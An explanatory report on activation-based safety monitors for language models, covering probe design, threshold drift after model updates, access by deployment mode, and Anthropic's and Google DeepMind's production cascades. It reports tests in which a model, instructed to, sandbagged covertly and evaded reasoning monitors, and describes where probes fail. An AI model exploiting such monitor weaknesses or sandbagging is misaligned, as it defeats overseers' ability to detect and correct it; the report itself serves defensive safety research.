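# Who can run internal-state safety monitors on AI models served by API, released as open weights or run on a device

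## What is an internal-state monitor, and what does it take to run one?

An internal-state monitor is a program that checks a language model for signs of misuse or misbehaviour by reading the numbers the model computes while it works. Most safety monitors instead read text, such as prompts, outputs, tool calls or the model's written reasoning, and anyone who has that text can run one. The internal numbers are harder to get because they exist only briefly, on the machine that runs the model, and are not in the text the user receives. Who can run an internal-state monitor therefore depends largely on how an organisation releases the model.

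### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it starts with a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. The list then goes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes the result. Each step adds its output to the list without changing the list's length, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers in the list at a given layer are the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's activation to score every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token based on those scores, and repeats the process.

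At the bottom of the stack, the word "bank" has the same list of numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A few layers up, the two lists differ because attention has added information from the earlier words. In the same way, the lists come to reflect broader features of a conversation, often including whether the user is asking for help with an attack.

A model has to compute activations to generate each token, but almost all of them are soon discarded. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, so one token yields about 655,000 numbers across the 80 layers, or 1.3 megabytes at the usual two bytes each. Keeping them all for a conversation of a thousand tokens would take 1.3 gigabytes. The serving engine (the software that runs a model for many requests at once) no longer needs a layer's activations after the next layer has used them. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes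 an open-source library that has to copy activations out before vLLM, a popular serving engine, overwrites them. For the length of a response, the engine does keep the key-value cache, a smaller store derived from the activations, which the attention steps use for later tokens.

### The probe

The commonest internal-state monitor is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for some property, such as harmful intent. Its main attraction is price. The model has already done the expensive work, so the probe itself is the only extra computation, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, sums the products, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

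$$p = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_d a_d + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_d$ are the numbers in the activation, $w_1, \dots, w_d$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The monitor flags the text if $p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. This works only if the property varies along such a direction, which is roughly true for certain concepts, according to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025).

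Suppose a toy model has activations of three numbers, and a probe has weights (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), constant −2 and threshold 0.9. A token in a harmless question has the activation (0.8, −1.2, 2.0). The weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6, and adding the constant gives 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, which is below the threshold, so the probe raises no flag. A later token, in a request to break into a server, has the activation (2.0, 0.4, 2.3). The weighted sum is 5.5, and adding the constant gives 3.5. The score is now about 0.97, so the probe flags the token.

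A conversation has many tokens, so the probe's designer has to decide how to combine their scores. Averaging the two totals above gives 2.05 and a score of 0.89, just under the threshold, so an averaging probe would not flag this conversation. Kramár and colleagues found the same problem at full scale when they tested an averaging linear probe for cyberattack requests. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks buried in very long ones. A probe that took the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. They settled on a design that averages scores over short windows of tokens and uses the highest average, which missed 3% and wrongly flagged about 1%. Other designs carry information forward from earlier tokens. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes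 a probe of this kind with about 350,000 adjustable numbers, which is still tiny compared with the model it reads.

### How a team trains one

Training starts with labelled text. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, then removed the ambiguous ones and those where a single word, such as "trivial", revealed the label. Alfano and colleagues labelled each part of a conversation separately, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it have different labels.

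The team then runs each text through the model and stores the activations, usually from one layer near the middle. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by comparing layers on data they had set aside. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights and the constant until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. For a linear probe, this procedure is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats it as the baseline that more elaborate monitors have to beat. The language model does not change during fitting, and it does not need to have written the training text. Alfano and colleagues ran conversations produced by other models through their own model and collected the activations. A team can therefore reuse the same labelled text for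 many models, although each model needs its own probe.

Finally, the team sets the threshold using data it kept out of the fitting. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. A threshold becomes less reliable the more later traffic differs from the held-out data. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026), an averaging probe with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 3.9% on new data.

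Besides probes, internal-state monitors include tools that first pass the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses it as a few active features out of thousands, many with a recognisable meaning. *GateWatch* (2026) combines three or four such features with simple logic, though earlier tests found no consistent gain in accuracy over plain probes. Other tools translate an activation into a sentence or more of English. The one in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generates hundreds of tokens per activation and sometimes invents details, so it is better suited to investigations than to screening every request.

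### Five requirements

Running an internal-state monitor on a model in use has five requirements. How hard each one is to meet depends heavily on who runs the monitor and how the model is deployed.

1. Reading activations during the computation. A party that receives only the text no longer has the activations. Someone with the same weights and the exact text, hidden instructions and formatting included, can compute them again afterwards. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found that monitors trained on such recomputed activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on the live ones. But recomputation after the fact cannot stop a response that the user has already received.

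2. Owning a probe trained for that exact model. The weights of a probe mean something only in relation to one model's internal coordinates. In another model the third number of an activation stands for something else, and the list may not even have the same length. Ready-made monitors are scarce. Khatri's library ships without any trained probes, so its users must bring their own. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did release trained translators for several open models. Anyone else needs labelled text and enough access to collect activations for it. They do not strictly need the model's weights, because the fitting uses only the stored activations and the labels.

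3. Running the probe within the serving software. The standard extension points of engines such as vLLM expose only the final token scores, as Khatri explains, so the party that operates the engine has to install something extra or allow someone else to.

4. Having the authority to act on a flag. A monitor's result, or verdict, can lead to a blocked response, a closer check by a costlier monitor, a suspended account or a call to a human. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at the bottom of a stack that ends in a human response. An inline monitor can stop a response before the next token, which takes control over generation. An asynchronous monitor observes without delaying the response, and its verdict is useful only if it reaches someone who can do something about it.

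5. Keeping the probe valid as the model changes. Developers and deployers retrain, compress and replace models, and a probe does not adjust by itself.

The fifth is easy to underrate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and then altered the models in twelve ways. Duan measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, did so in 43–54%. The damage was mostly repairable. A correction that aligns the new activations with the old, and needs no labels, fixed all 111 failures Duan tried it on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box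 Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) presents probes designed to prevent this damage by describing each activation through its similarity to a set of reference examples. On one small model, ordinary probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC after fine-tuning, while the best of these probes lost less than 0.05 on average.

A good AUROC does not show that the threshold still works. If an update adds 1.7 to every total in the toy probe, the harmless token moves from 0.6 to 2.3, its score rises to 0.91, and the probe now flags it. AUROC does not change, because the harmful token still scores higher. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 11 of their 18 test cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled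 or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. This takes little work for someone who knows that the model has changed and can run the new version, but a deployer whose supplier swaps the model without notice may not know that the threshold needs resetting.

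### Parties, deployment modes and access

Four parties have an interest in running such monitors. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The deployer builds it into a product or service. An auditor is an outside body, private or governmental, that examines the model or its safeguards. The end user is the person who uses the model or the product built on it. The host is the organisation whose machines run the model, and may be the developer, the deployer or a third company such as a cloud provider.

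The deployment mode settles where the activations come into being:

| Deployment mode | Who holds the weights | Where the activations arise |
|---|---|---|
| Served by API: customers send text over the internet and get text back | The developer, and the host if that is another company | On the host's machines |
| Released as open weights: anyone may download the trained parameters | Anyone who downloads them | Wherever someone runs a copy |
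| Run on a device: the model sits on a phone or laptop | A copy is on the device, though its owner may not be able to open it | On the end user's hardware |

The modes can overlap. When a cloud company serves an open-weight model by API, its customers see no more of the activations than they would with a closed model, unless they download the weights and run a copy themselves.

Auditors and researchers also sort access by depth. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model assigned to each token. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output. The distinction between grey-box and white-box access matters because a host could share activations with an outside party without sharing the weights. However,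 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) counts any method that inspects activations as white-box monitoring.

One organisation often holds several of these roles. Google trains Gemini, builds it into its own products and runs misuse probes on it there, so it can meet all five requirements without anyone else's permission. A small company might instead download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and rent a cloud provider's managed service to run it. That company is the deployer and also partly the developer, since it has changed the weights, which may have put any existing probe out of date. But the activations are computed on the cloud provider's machines, in serving software that the company may be unable to modify.

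## What do internal signals add to what can be read in the text?

A company that cannot modify its host's serving software can still run a text monitor on every prompt and response. How much it loses without access to activations depends on the risk. When a user asks for help with an attack, the request is visible in the text, and a good text monitor detects it about as well as a probe that reads the model's activations, or better. Activations could matter far more when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because the text may look like an honest mistake. Researchers have compared the two approaches closely on harmful requests and responses, but hardly at all on concealed misconduct.

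### Harm that shows in the words

Probes look best against text monitors that nobody has prepared for the task. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, to recognise harmful prompts. Their examples came from WildGuardMix, a labelled collection with many disguised requests: about 87,000 for training and 1,700 for testing. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful prompts that the monitor flags):

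$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A linear probe scored 86.9 out of 100, and a more elaborate probe, which also multiplies entries of the activation together to capture how they interact, scored 88.5. Among the text monitors, GPT-4o mini scored 86.6, Claude 3 Haiku 83.2, o3-mini 82.0, and Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model with 8 billion parameters, 76.9. The comparison favored the probes because they were trained on WildGuardMix's own labels, while the text monitors applied a general idea of harm and the general-purpose models used a prompt that had not been tuned.

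McKenzie and colleagues put more work into the text monitors, and the probes' advantage disappeared. They were trying to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. For each prompted text monitor, they tried four prompt templates and kept one that had done well in early trials. They also fine-tuned several smaller models on the synthetic conversations they used for the probes. They then tested every monitor on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, tool use and hostile prompts.

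The probes, which read Llama-3.3-70B's internal activations, averaged an AUROC above 0.91. They did better than the text monitors with about a billion parameters and some of those with 8 or 12 billion, but worse than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two large prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B itself. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the text monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

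The probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B once McKenzie and colleagues added labelled examples from the same sources as the test data. As few as 32 examples made a clear difference. However, the fine-tuned text monitors did not get these examples, so the gain may come more from the examples than from the activations.

Guan and colleagues came closest to comparing probes and text monitors on equal terms. They trained four probes and one text monitor, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, on data from the same source and tested them on responses from the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They also tested a ready-made safety model, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. Each monitor judged complete responses, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, and also judged responses as they unfolded. The table shows results for the text monitors and the two strongest probes.

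| Monitor | AUROC, complete response | Caught / false alarms, complete response | Caught / false alarms, as the response unfolds | Median point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 98.6% / 19.0% | 90.8% / 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 96.2% / 12.2% | 91.3% / 1.7% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 98.3% / 6.2% | 57.5% / 16.3% | 16% |
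| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 96.8% / 5.6% | 94.8% / 5.8% | 3% |

The text monitors did better overall on complete responses. The averaging probe caught slightly more harmful responses than either text monitor, but it also flagged about three times as many safe ones. The results were more mixed when the monitors read responses as they unfolded. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful responses and raised its alarms earliest, but the rolling-window probe flagged less than a third as many safe responses as Qwen3Guard did. That is an advantage for an inline monitor, because each false alarm interrupts someone. The fine-tuned text monitor was nearly perfect on complete responses but missed more than 40% of the harmful ones in this test, so a monitor that scores well on finished text may not work well inline.

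Tillman and Mossing, who worked with GPT-4o, also found that the best method depended on how much labelled data was available. Their tasks included finding harassment and violence in text and telling the model's correct factual answers from its wrong ones. Asking the model worked reasonably well and needed no labelled examples, but with enough examples, probes could do substantially better. They also tried a hybrid method, which asked the model the question but applied a probe to its activations instead of using its answer. This needed fewer examples than an ordinary probe, but it requires an extra pass through the model for every passage.

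Across these studies, the quality of the training data and the care put into the text monitor explain the results at least as well as the choice between activations and text. A deployer that can afford to run a good text monitor on all its traffic loses little accuracy on harm visible in the text by going without a probe. But a probe costs very little to run, which makes it practical to screen all traffic.

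### Using both

Two monitors are more useful together if they make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with a cascade. The probe scored every conversation. The researchers then sent a fixed share to a text monitor, choosing those with scores closest to the median, where they assumed the probe was least certain. They averaged the two scores for these conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest.

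At a given computing budget, the cascade usually beat either monitor alone. A cascade that sent 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B performed as well as using that model on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters improved the probe's results even though that model alone was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two picked up partly different information.

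The strongest and weakest text monitors were exceptions. No cascade beat the best result from the strongest, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, and adding the weakest, a prompted Gemma-3-1B, gave much worse results than using the probe alone. These results suggest that a cascade would bring savings but no extra accuracy to someone who already runs an excellent text monitor on everything. Savings matter a lot at scale, and the developers of Gemini and Claude have built cascades of this kind.

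### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

All these tests concern harm that appears in a prompt or a response. Text monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Alfano and colleagues note that this reasoning can reveal misconduct that is harder to detect from actions and outputs alone. If that remains true, a party that reads only text may still see most of what it needs. The best evidence that this may change comes from OpenAI, which measured a fall in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals.

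OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the monitorability of Astra with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can work out what a model did and why. It gave each model a range of tasks and had a copy of Sol, acting as the monitor, answer questions about the model's conduct. The monitor saw only the chain of thought in some runs, only the actions and outputs in others, and everything in the rest. It judged Astra less accurately than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought, and also when it saw everything. It judged Astra more accurately than Sol when it saw only the actions and outputs.

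Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, the gap mostly closed at the longer lengths. It persisted on tasks about destructive actions and on health questions in which the patient stated an opinion. In these cases, OpenAI could show statistically that a change to the task had shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change.

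Astra also has far more control than Sol over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own version and found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. It also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

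These abilities matter most for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which reads both actions and reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the knowledge test, even without the instruction to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

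Sabotage was much easier to catch than deliberately wrong answers, probably because sabotage leaves actions on the record, while a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out a harmful side task in secret, a sensitive monitor with the full record almost always detected it, although Astra sometimes kept the production system from raising its most urgent alert. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Nearly all the evasion followed explicit instructions. Without such instructions, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

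Customers who use Astra through the API are less able to monitor it than these figures suggest, because OpenAI's monitors read Astra's raw reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that the user API did not consistently provide even summaries of that reasoning, and up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A customer who received so few would have little to monitor except actions and outputs.

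OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release concludes that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought. The system card lists activation monitoring, confessions by the model and combinations of methods among the alternatives under investigation. OpenAI reports "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve.

A model's unwritten reasoning still has to take place in its activations, so the less the model writes, the larger the share of the evidence that is internal. This is a sound reason to look at activations, but it does not show that anyone can find the evidence there. The three views that OpenAI compared were all text, so we can't tell from the results whether a probe would have caught the sandbagging that the text monitors missed.

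### Do activations hold anything that the text lacks?

A model's activations depend on the prompt, so a probe that succeeds may only be recovering information that a careful reader of the prompt could find. To test whether the probe detects anything more, researchers need a question whose answer is not written in the transcript.

Oldfield and colleagues built such a test for their 2026 study of original computations. They gave four open-weight models short stories from an online forum and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. The user's message hinted at one answer. If a model gave that answer, the monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In a second task, two of the four models reviewed proposed software changes while hidden instructions told them to accept. The transcript shows the hint and the answer, but not whether one caused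 the other. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning, so the monitors could not find an explanation there.

On the forum stories, monitors that read the original computations had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. Monitors trained on a second reading, in which the same model processed the same words reformatted as one long quoted message, scored 0.95 to 0.97. Across both tasks, using the original computations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Paraphrasing the story lowered the scores more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. So most of the useful information is preserved as long as the exact words are. However, all of these monitors used the same model's computations, so the comparison does not show whether a different model could have done as well from the same text.

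The average gain was small, but original computations helped notably more on stories where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. In those cases the meaning of the text does not determine what the model will do, so the original run can add more information. Oldfield and colleagues also found that one number from that run, the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers, gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 without any reading of activations. A host that shares token probabilities could therefore provide part of the benefit without giving access to activations.

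The same study confirmed that activations can in principle carry information absent from the text. The researchers either added a fixed pattern to one model's activations or subtracted it, at random, and their monitors learned to distinguish the two cases, although the transcript held no clue. It is uncertain how often a real safety problem leaves a trace in the activations but not in the text. Oldfield and colleagues cite two other recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over those that used only text. In a third, researchers used the activations a model produced while reading only a description of the nouns and entities in the original text, and predicted fairly well whether the model would be correct.

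### False cues and unfamiliar data

Probes sometimes rely on surface cues. McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult prompts by hand and found that their probe rated a harmless story about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an emergency exit. When they deleted "emergency", the probe rated it as low-stakes. Humour and ethical-sounding vocabulary could lower the score of a serious prompt. The probe did use more than word statistics, since a classifier built on those alone did significantly worse on the six datasets. But *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even an AUROC of 0.998 need not mean that a monitor of AI agents has identified malicious content. If all the attacks in a test set share some quirk of format, for instance, a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting the quirk.

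Such shortcuts tend to fail on new data. In the 2025 study, Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The linear probe had an F1 score of 46. It caught 79% of the toxic prompts, roughly 290 of them, but it also flagged about 590 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its flags were wrong. The more elaborate probe had an F1 score of 58. On a set of texts that OpenAI labelled for content moderation, both probes flagged about a third of the harmless examples.

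Much of this reflects disagreement over what counts as harmful. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels as acceptable but Oldfield and colleagues think a monitor could reasonably flag. A deployer has the same problem whatever the cause, because the monitor enforces somebody else's policy. The deployer can change a prompted text monitor by rewriting its instructions, but changing a probe requires collecting new labelled examples and retraining it on the model's activations.

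Text monitors can also do worse on unfamiliar data. On the two datasets that McKenzie and colleagues kept entirely separate from development, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse than a smaller fine-tuned Llama that had matched it elsewhere. The probes beat every text monitor except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on one of these datasets, a set of hostile prompts, but did worse than almost all of them on the other, which was about mental health. McKenzie and colleagues could not explain that failure. They also warn that carefully targeted attacks, often aided by access to the model's weights, can fool probes, and they advise against basing a critical decision on a single probe.

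Anthropic's interpretability team takes a similar view of its own methods. In its December 2026 priorities update, Lindsey described tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on these tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Which risks call for activations

The evidence for monitoring internal signals is strongest for harms that are visible in the conversation, which are also the harms that a party without access to those signals can best detect. Probes detect harmful requests and dangerous answers well enough to select what a better monitor should check, and the best probes raise few false alarms while monitoring a response as it is generated. A deployer with access only to text can get similar or better protection if it pays for a strong text monitor. This evidence is incomplete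 because Guan and colleagues, for example, did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor, so the ranking of probes and text monitors could change under determined attack.

Activations are modestly better than text at showing whether something in the input, such as a user's opinion or a planted instruction, has influenced the model. The 2026 study by Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors with access to the model's original computations were also better at predicting how it would have responded to a hint it had not seen. This could help identify easily influenced models before anyone exploits them, though the tests covered only models of 12 to 32 billion parameters choosing between two answers.

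Deception is the most promising case, though a much less certain one. Tillman and Mossing describe earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected deceptive behaviour well, often better than methods that used only the text. For sandbagging, the risk on which OpenAI's text monitors failed most clearly, none of these studies compares a probe with a text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues list as an open question whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. If so, a party that reads only text could not detect those states even with a better text monitor.

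## How do developers monitor the models they serve themselves?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all run probes on models they serve themselves, and each has publicly described how its monitoring works. The probes mostly select the small share of traffic that gets a more expensive check. Anthropic's results, which are the most complete, suggest that the main benefit of adding a probe was a much lower cost. Outsiders can test whether these systems block harmful requests, but they cannot verify the figures for live traffic. When a closed model runs on another company's cloud, the public terms do not make clear whether a probe is running.

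### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers, used two text monitors to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One monitor read the prompt and the other read the response. Anthropic reports that the system raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

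It starts with a linear probe that scores every exchange while Claude is still generating the response. The version that the researchers studied most closely read the activations from all of Claude's layers, joined into one long list, because more attacks got through when they used fewer layers. A score for a single token is noisy, so during training they averaged the probe's totals over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens:

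$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Here $z_t$ is the weighted sum plus the constant at token $t$, before the sigmoid. Suppose that in a window of sixteen tokens, $z_t$ is −3 at fifteen of them and 8 at the other one. The average is about −2.3, so the system does not flag the window. If $z_t$ is 2 at all sixteen tokens, the average is 2, which counts as stronger evidence of harm although no single value is close to 8. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing only one number between tokens.

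The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. A harmful exchange may open with a hundred harmless tokens, and a probe that learned to score all of them as harmful would also flag innocent conversations that open the same way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's error by how harmful the probe currently scored it:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

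A token with a smoothed total of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with −3. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the probe's training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second stage, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier. This classifier reads the prompt and the response together. The final score combines both monitors:

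$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe total of 3 and a classifier total of −4 give a result of −0.15. If the cut-off were 0, the response would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

The probe's score stays in the final decision because the two monitors make different mistakes. The researchers compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same exchanges they tested on, which somewhat inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

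To see what each change contributed, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Compute overhead (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
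| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The figures in the last row come partly from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic to measure it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic calculates an 87% drop by comparing this 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system. In the researchers' comparison, however, the earlier design refused only 0.073% of live queries, and the two-stage design without a probe refused slightly fewer than the version with one.

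The fall in cost is much clearer. Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher on a cheaper model, because the Haiku classifier costs the same whichever model it guards.

The red-teaming took an estimated 1,736 hours. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers found one such method, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions. This is a good result for a system so cheap to run, but it does not show that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate for the two-stage design without a probe, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be chance.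 The result also depends on who is attacking. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal methods against the design without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google DeepMind's probes for very long prompts

Google DeepMind's published work covers a different risk, requests for help with cyberattacks, and its probes monitor only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their hardest problem was handling long prompts, which can reach about a million tokens in Gemini. In the long-prompt tests, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

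Averaging over all tokens fails on such prompts, and so does an attention probe, which learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight. The weights have to add up to one, so a harmful token's share shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If one harmful token gets 148 times the weight of each harmless token, it has about 13% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 0.02% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks.

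The researchers' remedy, which they call MultiMax, uses maximums in place of the weighted average:

$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\left(v_h^{\top} y_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it. Each of the $H$ heads scores every token in the prompt using its own learned weights $v_h$, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head. Harmless text can therefore no longer dilute a harmful passage. However, a longer prompt gives each head more chances to produce a high score by accident. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, a probe that uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

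Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, against 2.64% for the selected probe, which had learned only from short prompts. The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, so it can be low even when a monitor misses many attacks:

| Errors on the test sets | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted |
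|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks developed over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

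The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models, so the researchers combined the two kinds of monitor in a cascade with two thresholds:

$$
f_{\text{cascade}}(S) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } f_p(S) \le \tau_1 \\
f_{\text{LM}}(S) & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(S) < \tau_2 \\
1 & \text{if } f_p(S) \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

Google's system passes a prompt if the probe's score, $f_p$, is at or below $\tau_1$, and flags it without a second check if the score is at or above $\tau_2$. If the score falls between the two thresholds, a prompted language model, $f_{\text{LM}}$, classifies the text. Anthropic's design has no upper threshold, so a high score from its probe always leads to a second check. Moving Google's thresholds further apart sends more traffic to the language model and raises the cost.

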